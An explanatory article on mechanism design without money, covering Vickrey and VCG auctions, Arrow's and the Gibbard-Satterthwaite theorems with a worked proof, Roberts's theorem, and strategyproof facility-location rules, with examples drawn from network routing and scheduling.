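# Mechanism Design Without Payments: The Impossibility Theorems and Their Limits on Routing and Scheduling

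## What is a mechanism, and why do computer systems often do without payments?

Mechanism design, a field of economics and now also of computer science, studies joint decisions in which the participants know things that the decision-maker does not. A government planning a bridge does not know what the bridge is worth to each resident, and a network operator with one free transmission slot does not know who needs it most. They can ask, but everyone who answers has a stake in the decision and may have reason to lie. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a system of messages with a fixed rule for turning them into an outcome. In 1972 he brought in the incentives of the people who send the messages.

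According to *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008), payments between participants are fundamental to most positive results in mechanism design, but most computer systems have no good way to make them. How much a designer can still achieve without money depends on a handful of theorems and their exact assumptions.

### One slot, two users

An *agent* is a participant with its own preferences, such as a user, the owner of a job waiting to run, or a company that operates a network. Suppose two agents, Ann and Bill, want the same slot on a network, which is worth 10 to Ann and 4 to Bill. These are *private preferences*, meaning that each agent knows only their own value.

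A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the agents' reports into an outcome and, where possible, payments. Giving a slot for free to the agent who reports the larger number is a mechanism, and so is tossing a coin and ignoring the reports. Agents can report things other than prices. For example, a job owner may report how long a job will run, and a network operator may report which routes it has.

*Surplus* is the total value the agents get from the outcome, so it is 10 if Ann gets the slot and 4 if Bill does. A *transfer* is money that one party pays another, such as a payment of 4 from Ann to the operator.

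Suppose the operator asks both users how much the slot is worth to them and gives it, free, to whoever names the larger number. If both answer honestly, Ann gets the slot and Bill gets nothing. But if Bill says 11 instead of 4, he gets a slot worth 4 to him. Ann can see this coming and say 20, so Bill says 100. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* starts with this free auction as a natural idea that fails, since every bidder gains by exaggerating. The bids soon stop reflecting what the slot is worth to each user, and if Bill happens to name the larger number, the surplus drops from 10 to 4.

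Making the winner pay its own bid removes the incentive to exaggerate but creates an incentive to underbid. If Ann, who values the slot at 10, bids 10 and wins, she gains nothing. If she bids 5, she still beats Bill and gains 5. Her best bid is just above Bill's, but she does not know his bid and has to guess. If she bids 3.2 and Bill bids 3.5, the slot goes to Bill, even though Ann values it more.

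In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey worked out what sensible bidders would do here. He looked for what is now called a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If there are two bidders, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the equilibrium is for each to bid half its value. The item still goes to the bidder who values it more, because that bidder bids more. But Vickrey also showed that when the bidders draw their values from different ranges, the item can go to the one who values it less.

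### Why the second price makes honesty best

Vickrey's remedy was to give the item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. If both users are honest, Ann gets the slot, pays 4 and is 6 better off. The table below shows what happens when only one of them lies.

| Who reports what | Gets the slot? | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann says 10 (honest) | yes | 4 | 6 |
| Ann says 50 | yes | 4 | 6 |
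| Ann says 5 | yes | 4 | 6 |
| Ann says 3 | no | – | 0 |
| Bill says 4 (honest) | no | – | 0 |
| Bill says 9 | no | – | 0 |
| Bill says 11 | yes | 10 | −6 |

No lie in the table beats honesty, and the same is true for any numbers. If the highest report among the other agents is p, an agent who reports more than p gets the slot at price p, and one who reports less gets nothing. The agent's report therefore determines whether it gets the slot, but not the price. An agent with value v wants the slot at price p only when v is above p, and reporting v gets it the slot in exactly those cases. A lie can change the outcome only by losing the agent a slot worth at least p to it, or by winning it a slot worth at most p.

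Charging the winner the third-highest report instead of the second would make lying profitable again. If a third user values the slot at 2, Bill can report 11, beat Ann's 10, pay 2 and gain 2. Vickrey considered and rejected this variant because bidders would again have to outguess each other.

A rule like the second-price auction is *strategyproof*, meaning that honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report. *Incentive-compatible* is a weaker condition, which requires only that honesty is in each agent's interest when the others are honest. Suppose again that values lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and that a mechanism gives the slot to the higher report and charges the winner half of what it reported. If Bill is honest and Ann knows only the range, she can do no better than tell the truth, because the mechanism already does the halving she would otherwise do herself.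 But if her value is 10 and she finds out that Bill said 4, she will say 4.1 and pay 2.05 instead of 5. The rule is therefore incentive-compatible but not strategyproof. Some authors, including Nisan, treat the two words as synonyms, so it is worth checking which condition a theorem is about.

Moving the bidders' own calculation into the rule, as in this example, works in general. Economists call this the revelation principle. If a mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, so does some mechanism that asks participants for the truth and gives them a reason to tell it. This matters for impossibility results because a proof that no truthful mechanism can do something also shows that no indirect mechanism can do it in equilibrium.

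### Where the money goes

Ann loses the 4 she pays, but the operator receives it, so society loses nothing. Her gain of 10 − 4 = 6 and the operator's gain of 4 add up to 10, the full value of the slot to the user who wants it most. The prospect of paying 10 deterred Bill from taking the slot from her.

This depends on who receives the money. Suppose Ann and Bill split the proceeds equally. If Bill is honest, he gets 2. If he says 9, Ann pays 9 and he gets 4.5, so he will lie. The prize committee at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the general dilemma this way: returning surplus funds to the participants destroys their reason to be truthful, and wasting the funds is inefficient. The operator is a suitable recipient because it is not bidding, but it could be tempted to invent a bid of 9.99, just under Ann's. Vickrey recognized this problem and suggested that a trustworthy third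 party hold the sealed bids.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the idea from one slot to general problems. Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the largest total. Each agent then pays an amount equal to the harm its presence does to the others, which is the best total they could have had without it minus the total they get now. In the slot example, Bill would get a value of 4 if Ann were absent, so she pays 4. Bill's presence doesn't affect Ann, so he pays nothing. Honesty is best because an agent's own value minus its payment equals the total value for everyone minus a number the agent cannot influence. The agent therefore does best when the mechanism maximises the true total, and an honest report lets the mechanism do that. VCG is therefore strategyproof and always reaches the full surplus, provided money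 is available and, as in the slot example, a payment of 4 cancels 4 of value.

Even where payments are easy to make, hardly anyone uses the general form of VCG. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, explain why with an auction of two radio licences. One bidder wants only the pair, at $2 billion, and two others would each pay $2 billion for a single licence. VCG rightly gives the licences to the two single-licence bidders, but it charges them nothing, because the other bidders would get no more value if either were absent. That is bad for a seller, though it may be acceptable in a computer system meant only to allocate well. The paper's second objection matters more online. Suppose one bidder, who values a single licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion, replaces the two small bidders. It ought to lose, but if it can enter under two names and bid $2 billion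 for one licence under each, it wins both for free. Extra accounts cost little on many networks, so VCG is best treated as a benchmark for what payments could achieve in principle.

### Why the money is missing

Nisan calls the existence of money an assumption, though "a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances". In this theory, money measures how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, and it can be transferred between agents. Without money, a mechanism has neither the measure nor the transfers, which is why Bill's 11 cost him nothing in the free auction.

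Routing illustrates the infrastructure that payments need. In one of Nisan's examples, a different owner controls each link of a network, and a sender wants to buy a path. Suppose the cheapest path has two links, which cost their owners 1 and 2, and the only alternative path costs 5. VCG pays each owner the cost of the cheapest path that avoids its link, minus the cost of the other link on the chosen path, so the owners receive 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 − 1 = 4. The sender pays 7 for a path that costs the owners 3, and someone has to collect the money and pay both owners. On the Internet, this would have to happen across a great many operators, for traffic that crosses several of them.

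Hartline and Roughgarden describe transfers in most computer systems as "unpopular, undesirable, or technologically infeasible". They also point to the infrastructure that micropayments, very small automatic charges, would require. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, observe that computer scientists had made payments part of the definition of a mechanism. They object that payments on the Internet are notoriously hard to implement, mainly because of security and banking issues.

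Other obstacles to payments are ethical or institutional rather than technical. Schummer and Vohra (2011) note in *Mechanism Design without Money* that many political decisions must be made without money changing hands, and that patients who need an organ can arrange trades through their relatives but cannot legally buy one. Nothing forbids charging for shared clusters, the pools of machines that a company or university runs for its own staff. But the users are colleagues, the money would come out of the same organisation's budget, and a researcher with a small grant may have the more important job.

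These authors argue for their explanations, but none of them counts the systems that could charge and do not. The technical reasons may also weaken with time. Commercial cloud providers bill for machines by the hour or less, so scheduling does not itself rule out payment. Improvements in banking, however, would not lift the ban on buying organs. Hartline and Roughgarden treat the lack of transfers partly as a design decision, and ask how much a system would gain by adding them.

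### Transfers, burned payments, or nothing

With *transfers*, the second-price auction gives Ann the slot, and the surplus is the full 10. With *burned payments*, which are losses that nobody else gains, the operator might impose a delay on Ann that she minds as much as paying 4. She still gets the slot, but the surplus falls to 6. With *no payments of any kind*, the operator might toss a coin, which yields a surplus of 10 or 4 with equal probability, or 7 on average.

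The coin beats the delay here only because the two values are fairly close. If the slot were worth 20 to Ann, burning would leave 16 and the coin 12. A designer who can burn payments can also choose to burn none, so the best rule with burning is at least as good as the best rule without it. For a similar reason, the best rule with transfers is at least as good as the best rule with burning.

Some systems without payments collect no reports. Drivers and data senders often pick their own routes, and the question is how bad the result can get. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, considered selfish Internet users with no authority in charge and proposed the *price of anarchy*, the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. In an example from Procaccia's (2026) Harvard lecture slides, *The Price of Anarchy*, 200 travellers split evenly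 between two routes and take 30 minutes each. When a free connecting road is added, there is an equilibrium in which all 200 use it and take 40 minutes. They could all still arrive in 30 by ignoring the new road, so the price of anarchy is at least 4/3.

When a mechanism asks agents for reports but cannot make any report less attractive by penalizing it, agents can again exaggerate without penalty. Schummer and Vohra state that if agents may have any preferences over three or more possible outcomes, the only strategyproof rules are then dictatorships, which always pick the favourite outcome of one fixed agent.

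## What do Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem prove?

Suppose five networks meet at an exchange point and must all run the same configuration: X, Y or Z. No money changes hands, so they vote. X is already running and stays in place if there is a tie. Two networks rank the configurations X, Y, Z from best to worst, two rank them Y, X, Z, and the fifth ranks them Z, Y, X.

In a plurality vote, each network names one configuration. If all five networks vote honestly, X gets two votes, Y two and Z one, and X stays in place because of the tie. If the fifth network votes for Y instead of Z, Y wins three to two, and that network gets its second choice instead of its last.

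Under a points vote, each network gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, so second choices now count. If every network reports honestly, Y wins. The fifth network no longer has a reason to lie, but the networks that prefer X now do, as the table shows.

| What the networks report | X | Y | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | Y |
| One supporter of X puts Y last | 6 | 6 | 3 | X, by the tie rule |
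| All supporters of X and Y put the rival last | 4 | 5 | 6 | Z |

In the last row, the lies cancel out and the networks end up with the configuration that four of the five like least.

### Arrow's theorem

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule can combine several people's rankings into one ranking for the group. Majority votes between pairs of options do not always produce one. If three networks hold the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

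Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives two conditions that a reasonable rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking should meet. If everyone ranks X above Y, the group should too. And whether the group ranks X above Y should depend only on how each person ranks X against Y, not on where they put other options. Arrow's theorem is that if there are at least three options and people may hold any ranking, the only rules that meet both conditions are those that always copy one fixed person's ranking.

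The points vote breaks the second condition. When one supporter of X moved Z above Y, its ranking of X against Y stayed the same, but the group's result went from Y ahead of X to a tie. Arrow's theorem is about combining rankings consistently and doesn't involve lying, but the lying network exploited the same dependence on Z that Arrow's condition forbids. Reny prints the proofs of Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem side by side, and they are nearly the same argument.

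### The theorem, stated exactly

Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, independently proved a conjecture that strategic voting is unavoidable. They showed that if at least three outcomes can occur and agents may rank them in any order, every deterministic strategyproof rule is a dictatorship. A rule is deterministic if the agents' reports settle the outcome without chance. Gibbard derived the result from Arrow's theorem, while Satterthwaite proved it directly.

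Whether the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies depends on how many outcomes can actually occur. It does not apply to a ballot with ten names if only two of them can ever win. Similarly, the dictator in a dictatorship gets its favourite among the outcomes that can occur.

Gibbard's theorem is more general and covers any procedure in which agents choose actions and the actions determine an outcome, including votes in several rounds and scores out of 100. Unless the procedure is a dictatorship or has at most two outcomes, some agent will, for some preferences, have no action that is best regardless of what the others do. Asking networks how strongly they prefer X therefore does not help. *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) also shows that voting rules based on such intensities cannot be strategyproof.

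### A proof for two agents and three outcomes

Suppose Ann and Bill each run a network and rank three outcomes, X, Y and Z. XYZ means the ranking with X best and Z worst. A strategyproof rule picks one outcome for every pair of rankings, and each outcome wins for at least one pair. The proof shows that the rule either always picks Ann's favourite or always picks Bill's. Its early steps follow Reny, who gives them for any number of agents.

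Strategyproofness implies *monotonicity*: a winning outcome keeps winning as long as no agent lowers it relative to any other outcome. Suppose X wins when Ann reports the ranking R, and she then switches to a ranking S that keeps everything that was below X in R below it. Suppose this changes the winner to Y. If R is Ann's true ranking, she can get Y by reporting S, so strategyproofness requires that R put X above Y. Then S also puts X above Y. But if S is her true ranking, she gets Y by reporting honestly and X, which she prefers, by reporting R. This contradicts strategyproofness, so Y cannot win. The same argument rules out Z and applies to Bill. If both rankings change, we apply it to one agent at a time.

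If every outcome can occur, monotonicity implies *unanimity*, meaning that X wins whenever both agents rank it first. Since every outcome can occur, X wins for some pair of rankings. By monotonicity, X still wins after we move it to the top of both rankings and reorder Y and Z below it in any way.

It follows that Y cannot win if both agents prefer X to Y. If Y did win, we could lift X to the top of both rankings. X was already above Y, so Y would not fall relative to any alternative and would still win by monotonicity. But by unanimity, X would have to win.

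Now suppose Ann reports XYZ and Bill reports YXZ. Z cannot win, because both prefer X to it. Suppose X wins, and Bill then changes his report to YZX. Y cannot win now, because then Bill could have gained by making this report when his true ranking was YXZ. Z cannot win either, because both agents rank Y above Z. So X still wins, although Bill now ranks it last. In every other pair of rankings where Ann puts X first, both agents rank X at least as high as they do here, so by monotonicity X wins whenever Ann ranks it first.

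If Y had won the original disagreement, the same argument with the roles swapped would show that Bill gets Y whenever he ranks it first. For any two outcomes, the agent who wins such a disagreement always gets the winning outcome when they rank it first.

Now suppose Ann reports YZX and Bill reports ZYX. X cannot win. If Z won, Bill would get Z whenever he ranked it first. That is impossible because Ann gets X whenever she ranks X first, and the rule cannot pick both. So Y wins, and Ann always gets Y when she ranks it first. The same argument with Y and Z exchanged shows that she always gets Z when she ranks it first, so Ann is a dictator.

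The last step requires a third outcome. To show that Ann always gets Y, we needed Bill to want something other than X or Y. If X and Y are the only outcomes, the rule "X, unless both prefer Y" is strategyproof and has no dictator. Either agent can insist on X, but these powers never conflict.

### More than two agents

Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, follows a 2001 proof by Arunava Sen and extends the result by adding one agent at a time. Suppose Carol joins Ann and Bill. If Ann and Bill must submit the same ranking, the rule becomes a two-agent rule for the pair and Carol. The pair cannot gain by lying together, because they could switch to the lie one after the other, and neither switch can help an agent with their shared true ranking. By the two-agent theorem, either Carol or the pair is therefore a dictator under this rule.

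If Carol decides the winner whenever Ann and Bill report the same ranking, she also decides it when they disagree. Suppose she wants X, but Y wins when Ann reports R and Bill reports S. X wins if both report R or both report S. If Bill's true ranking were R and Ann reported R, he could change the winner from X to Y by reporting S. No voter can gain by lying, so R must put X above Y. But if Ann's true ranking were R and Bill reported S, she could change the winner from Y to X by reporting S, so R must also put Y above X, which is a contradiction.

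If the pair is the dictator, then for each report Carol might make, Ann and Bill face a two-agent rule, and one of them is its dictator. It must be the same one for every report, because otherwise Carol's report would select the dictator, and she could sometimes gain by lying. For example, suppose Ann decides if Carol ranks X above Y, and Bill decides if she ranks Y above X. If Ann wants Y, Bill wants X and Carol prefers X to Y, an honest report gets Carol Y and a lie gets her X. The same argument extends the result to a fourth agent and each one after that.

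Other proofs handle all the agents at once. Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, starts with the group of all agents, which can always impose an outcome that all its members rank first. He then shows that any group of two or more with this power contains a smaller group that also has it, so the group can be shrunk to a single agent. Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, gives a computer-checked proof.

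### Two outcomes, and rankings that cannot occur

With two outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof, because a vote for X can only help X. The same is true if X needs two thirds of the votes to win.

Splitting a choice among three outcomes into a series of majority votes does not get around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Take the three networks with the circular rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY, and let them vote on X against Y, then on the winner against Z. If all vote honestly, X beats Y and then loses to Z, which the first network ranks last. But if the first network votes for Y in the first round, Y wins and then beats Z. Each vote is strategyproof on its own, but the series has three possible outcomes, so the theorem applies to it.

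The proof also relied on agents being able to hold any ranking. If the outcomes lie on a line, such as shorter or longer timeouts, and each agent likes an outcome less the further it is from the agent's favourite, then there are strategyproof rules without a dictator. The theorem also doesn't apply to the free auction in which Bill said 11 for a slot worth 4 to him, because that auction had only two outcomes and everyone knew how each user ranked them. The operator could not learn how much each user wanted the slot, which causes a different kind of loss.

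### Rules that use chance

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), Gibbard let the reports determine the probability of each outcome and assumed that agents want the highest expected value. In two of his examples, no one has a reason to lie. One is to draw a ballot at random and select its first choice. The other is to draw two outcomes at random and hold a majority vote between them.

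For the five networks, drawing a ballot picks X with probability 2/5, Y with probability 2/5 and Z with probability 1/5. Drawing a pair picks Y with probability 2/3 and X with probability 1/3, because Y beats X by three votes to two and both beat Z. Drawing a pair has a serious flaw, because even if all five networks ranked Y first, the pair would leave Y out a third of the time.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this type is equivalent to picking a simple rule at random, with fixed probabilities, where each simple rule either depends on only one agent's report or can produce only two outcomes. If there are at least three outcomes, and the rule must never pick an outcome that everyone ranks below some other outcome, only *random dictatorship* remains, in which a dictator is chosen by lot with probabilities that do not depend on the reports. Without randomness, the dictator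 is always the same agent, which gives a new proof of the 1973 theorem.

Random dictatorship can be wasteful. Suppose X, Y and Z are worth 10, 9 and 0 to Ann and 0, 9 and 10 to Bill. Drawing a ballot at random gives each an average of 5, but choosing Y for certain would give each 9. Gibbard showed that if we also rule out this kind of waste, only an ordinary dictatorship remains. He considered all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to make decisions. That judgement is not part of the theorem, and a group that cares most about equal treatment may reasonably accept a random ballot.

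The deterministic theorem still holds if agents may be indifferent between outcomes, but Gibbard's result about mixtures does not, because a rule can then let a second agent choose among the outcomes that the dictator likes equally well. A voting rule that breaks ties by tossing a coin counts as a rule that uses chance.

### Honesty that depends on beliefs

Incentive compatibility is easier to achieve than strategyproofness because it requires honesty to be a network's best choice only when the others are honest. Suppose three networks hold a plurality vote, and network 1's choice wins if they name three different configurations. Suppose also that each network believes every ranking is equally likely for each of the others. If network 2 or 3 names a configuration, that configuration wins with probability 5/9, and each of the other two wins with probability 2/9, so the network should name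 its favourite. Network 1 should also name its favourite, since the configuration it names wins with probability 7/9 and each of the others with probability 1/9. The rule is therefore incentive-compatible. All three configurations can win, and no network is a dictator, since networks 2 and 3 can outvote network 1.

This depends on the networks knowing little about each other. If network 2 prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and learns that network 1 will name X and network 3 will name Z, it should name Z, because honestly naming Y would result in X, its last choice.

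Another way to weaken the requirement is to assume that the agents know each other's preferences, and to ask only that the right outcomes be the Nash equilibria. *Implementation Theory*, a survey of such results, describes the findings for strategyproofness as mainly negative and those for Nash equilibrium as more positive. But the positive findings do not extend to a rule that must name exactly one right outcome for every set of rankings. Reny notes that any such rule must be monotonic if its outcomes are to be the equilibria, and the proof needed only monotonicity to derive a dictator. The positive findings come from accepting more than one outcome as right, or from restricting preferences.

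### What money changes, and what Roberts's theorem still rules out

With payments, an outcome is a configuration together with a payment from each agent, so there are far more than three outcomes. The theorem would still apply if agents could rank these in any order, but they can't, because everyone prefers "X for free" to "X for a payment of 4". *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) describes the usual assumption, called quasilinear preferences, that an agent's utility is the value it places on the configuration plus the money it receives. The proof above fails for these preferences because it moves any outcome to the top of a ranking, and nobody could rank "X for a payment of 4" first.

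This is why VCG, the mechanism that charges each agent for the harm it does to the others, can be strategyproof without a dictator. But payments don't make every rule possible. In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts proved a counterpart to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for agents who can pay. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state it as follows. Suppose at least three configurations can win and agents may place any values on them. If some system of payments makes a rule strategyproof, the rule must pick a configuration *a* that maximises

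λ₁v₁(a) + λ₂v₂(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) − κ(a).

Here vᵢ(a) is the value of *a* to agent i, λᵢ is that agent's fixed nonnegative weight, and κ(a) is a fixed handicap for configuration *a*. At least one weight must be positive. Economists call such rules affine maximisers. VCG is the case where all weights are 1 and all handicaps are 0.

Suppose Ann values X, Y and Z at 10, 6 and 0, and Bill values them at 0, 5 and 9. The totals are 10, 11 and 9, so VCG picks Y. If switching to Y has a fixed cost of 2 for the exchange point, the designer can set a handicap of 2 for Y, which lowers its total to 9, and X wins. Giving Ann a weight of 2 instead of using the handicap changes the totals to 20, 17 and 9, so X also wins.

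A designer might prefer to protect the worst-off agent by picking the configuration whose lowest value to any agent is highest. This rule is not an affine maximiser, and a small example shows why no payments can support it. Suppose Bill values X at 5 and Y at 20, and neither agent wants Z.

- If Ann values X at 5 and Y at 0, the lowest values are 5 for X and 0 for Y, so X wins.
- If Ann values X at 13 and Y at 7, the lowest values are 5 for X and 7 for Y, so Y wins.

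Ann's payment can depend on the configuration and on Bill's report, but not otherwise on her own report. If it did, she would choose whichever report led to the same configuration with the lowest payment. Let d be the extra amount she pays if X wins rather than Y. If she values X at 5 and Y at 0, she will be honest only if d is at most 5, since otherwise she would rather have Y. If she values X at 13 and Y at 7, she will be honest only if d is at least 6, since otherwise she would rather have X, and no number satisfies both conditions.

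Roberts also claimed the converse of his theorem, that every affine maximiser can be made strategyproof. Carbajal and colleagues point out that this can fail when some agents have zero weight. For example, if a rule always picks one of Ann's favourites and breaks her ties by choosing the one Bill likes least, Bill has a reason to lie.

The assumption that agents may place any value on any configuration matters more in practice. Mishra and Sen give an example where all values lie between 0 and 1 and a rule that is not an affine maximiser can be made strategyproof. They also show that, even with bounded values, a strategyproof rule that treats all configurations alike must maximise a weighted total. In many computing problems the values are more restricted still, because a job owner usually cares only about its own jobs. Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, offered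 a new proof partly in the hope of extending the theorem to scheduling, which Roberts's version does not cover.

### How often can an agent gain by lying, and how hard is it?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that someone can gain by lying in at least one situation. A designer might reasonably ignore that situation if it were very rare or if the right lie were very hard to find.

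Opportunities to gain by lying are not rare in small votes. In the earlier three-network plurality vote, network 1's choice wins if all three differ. Each network can have any of six rankings, so there are 216 combinations. A lie can help only if the three favourites differ, which happens in 48 of them. In three quarters of those 48, at least one of networks 2 and 3 prefers the other's favourite to network 1's and gains by voting for it. A lie therefore helps in 36 of the 216 combinations, or one in six.

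*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) proves a lower bound on how often someone can gain by lying. It covers any rule that differs from every non-manipulable rule on at least a fixed fraction of all combinations of rankings. If every combination is equally likely, the chance that someone can gain by lying is at least one divided by a polynomial in the number of agents, the number of outcomes and the inverse of that fraction. The chance therefore cannot shrink exponentially as more agents join, but it can still be quite small for a large group. Real preferences are also not uniformly random, and where most agents agree there may be little to gain.

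The other hope is that successful lies are hard to find. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) shows that for some rules whose winner is easy to compute, finding such a lie is computationally hard even for a small group. But these results concern the worst case as the number of outcomes grows. With three outcomes, an agent that knows the other reports has only five lies to try. With ten outcomes it has about 3.6 million, which a computer can check quickly when the rule is quick to run. Computational hardness may protect better when each outcome is a complete routing plan for a network and the number of plans is very large.

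When agents choose among a few configurations, the main protection against strategic voting is that they do not know how the others will vote. That protection weakens when the same networks vote repeatedly and can see earlier results.

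## Which honest rules exist when preferences are restricted?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that agents may rank the outcomes in any order, which Schummer and Vohra consider clearly unreasonable in most applications.

When five sites along a cable must share one server and each wants it nearby, their preferences are *single-peaked*: the outcomes lie on a line, each agent has a favourite point, and of two points on the same side of that favourite, the agent prefers the nearer one. For three points on a line, this excludes only the two rankings that put the middle point last. That restriction prevents the voting cycle among the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY, because each point comes last in one of them, so one of the three is excluded whichever point is in the middle.

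### Why the median is honest and the mean is not

The sites are at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10, and the operator has to ask them where they are. If it puts the server at the mean of the reports, honest reports put the server at 3.8. The site at 10 can move the server to 5.8 by reporting 20, or to 10 by reporting 41.

The median of the five reports is 2, and it stays at 2 if the site at 10 reports 20 or 41. That site can move the median only by reporting less than 2, which moves the server further away from it. With the other four reports at 0, 1, 2 and 6, the median is always the point between 1 and 2 closest to the fifth report. For every site, the others' reports fix an interval like this, and an honest report gets the site the best point in it. The same holds for a rule that always picks the lowest or second-lowest report.

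The median also minimises the total distance, which is 15 here, compared with 16.8 for the mean. Moving the server a little to the right of 2 brings it closer to two sites and takes it further from three. Procaccia and Tennenholtz add that no group of sites can all benefit by misreporting together.

### Moulin's theorem

Hervé Moulin's *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) describes every honest rule that asks each agent only for its favourite point and treats all agents alike. If agents may have any single-peaked preferences, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it returns the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed points that the designer chose in advance. A fixed point may be infinitely far to the left or right. If the rule must never pick a point when another would suit everyone better, n − 1 fixed points are enough.

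For the five sites, that means four fixed points, and the rule picks the fifth lowest of nine numbers.

- With two fixed points far to the left and two far to the right, the result is the ordinary median, 2.
- With all four far to the left, the result is the lowest report, 0.
- With all four at 5, the server goes to 5 unless every site is on the same side of 5, in which case it goes to the site nearest to 5.

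The last rule suits an operator with an existing server at 5 who wants to move it only if everyone agrees on the direction.

The case of a single agent shows why there are no other rules. Suppose a rule can put the server at 3 or at 7 but nowhere in between. An agent whose favourite is 5 might prefer either, but reports only the favourite, so the rule sometimes picks the wrong one. The agent would then do better to report 3 or 7. An honest rule's possible outcomes therefore cannot have gaps, and the rule has to pick the one nearest to the agent's favourite. If agents care only about distance, this argument fails, because an agent at 5 is indifferent between 3 and 7. A majority vote between 3 and 7 is then also strategyproof, although it is not one of Moulin's medians.

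### Approximation as the price of honesty

An operator might care more about the worst-off site than about the total distance. The best place is then 5, halfway between the two ends, where the largest distance is 5. But the midpoint rule is easy to manipulate, since the site at 10 can report 20 and get the server at 10.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed giving up the best outcome in exchange for honesty and measuring how much is lost. Their measure is the *approximation ratio*, the worst-case ratio of the cost of the rule's outcome to the lowest possible cost. Computer scientists usually approximate because the best answer takes too long to compute. Here the best answer is easy to compute, so the ratio measures only the loss from requiring honesty without payments.

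Payments would bring the ratio down to 1. Each site could pay the distance by which its report moves the server. The server is at 5 but would be at 3 without the site at 10, so that site pays 2 and is 5 away from the server, for a total of 7. No lie can reduce that total, because the distance from 10 to the server plus the distance from the server to 3 is always at least 7.

Without payments or randomness, the best ratio an honest rule can guarantee is 2, and picking the lowest report achieves it. For the five sites, this rule puts the server at 0, which is 10 away from the site at 10, so the ratio is 10/5 = 2. The median does slightly better here, with 8/5 = 1.6, but its ratio would also be 2 if three sites were at 0 and two at 10.

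No deterministic strategyproof rule can do better. Suppose Ann is at 0, Bill is at 10, and the rule picks a point y that is at least 5. (If y is below 5, the same argument works with the roles swapped.) Now suppose Bill is at y instead. The best place is y/2, and a rule with a ratio below 2 has to put the server strictly between Ann and Bill. But then Bill can report 10 and get the server at y, his own location. A strategyproof rule must therefore put it at y, which is twice as far from Ann as the best place.

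Using chance lowers the best ratio to 3/2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's rule picks the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the point halfway between them with probability 1/2. For the five sites, the expected largest distance is

¼ · 10 + ¼ · 10 + ½ · 5 = 7.5,

and 7.5/5 = 1.5. The probabilities are chosen so that exaggeration doesn't pay. If the site at 10 reports 12, the midpoint moves 1 closer to it, which is worth ½ · 1, but the highest report is now 2 away from it, which costs ¼ · 2. The two effects cancel. Beyond 20, the midpoint also moves away, and the site loses.

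No honest random rule does better. With Ann at 0 and Bill at 10, their expected distances from the server add up to at least 10, so one of them, say Bill, has an expected distance of at least 5. Now suppose Bill is at 20. The server's expected distance from the point 10 must still be at least 5, or Bill would have gained by reporting 20 when he was at 10. Since 10 is now the midpoint, the largest distance is 10 plus the server's distance from the midpoint, so it averages at least 15, while the best possible is 10.

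This kind of honesty holds only on average, because a site that knew the midpoint would be drawn would exaggerate. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, note that if a rule has to be honest for every outcome of the draw, randomization cannot bring the ratio below 2 by any fixed margin.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

These ratios settle the question for one server on a line. Recent work has mostly dealt with agents in a plane, higher-dimensional spaces, and several servers.

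| Problem | Best ratio of an honest rule using chance | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance, line | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Largest distance, plane, two agents | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Largest distance, plane, many agents | just under 2 | 1.605 |
| Total distance, plane | 1.273 | none known |
| Total distance, line, two servers | 3.519 | 1.207 |

An honest rule can serve two agents better in a plane than on a line. *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces* (Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon, 2026) treats the two reported locations as opposite corners of a square and tosses a coin to place the server at one of the other two corners. If Ann and Bill are 10 apart, each is 7.07 from the server, compared with 5 if it were midway between them, so the ratio is √2. Exaggerating doesn't help because a larger square also moves the server further to the side. The paper proves that this rule is optimal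 among those unaffected by shifting, rotating or rescaling the map.

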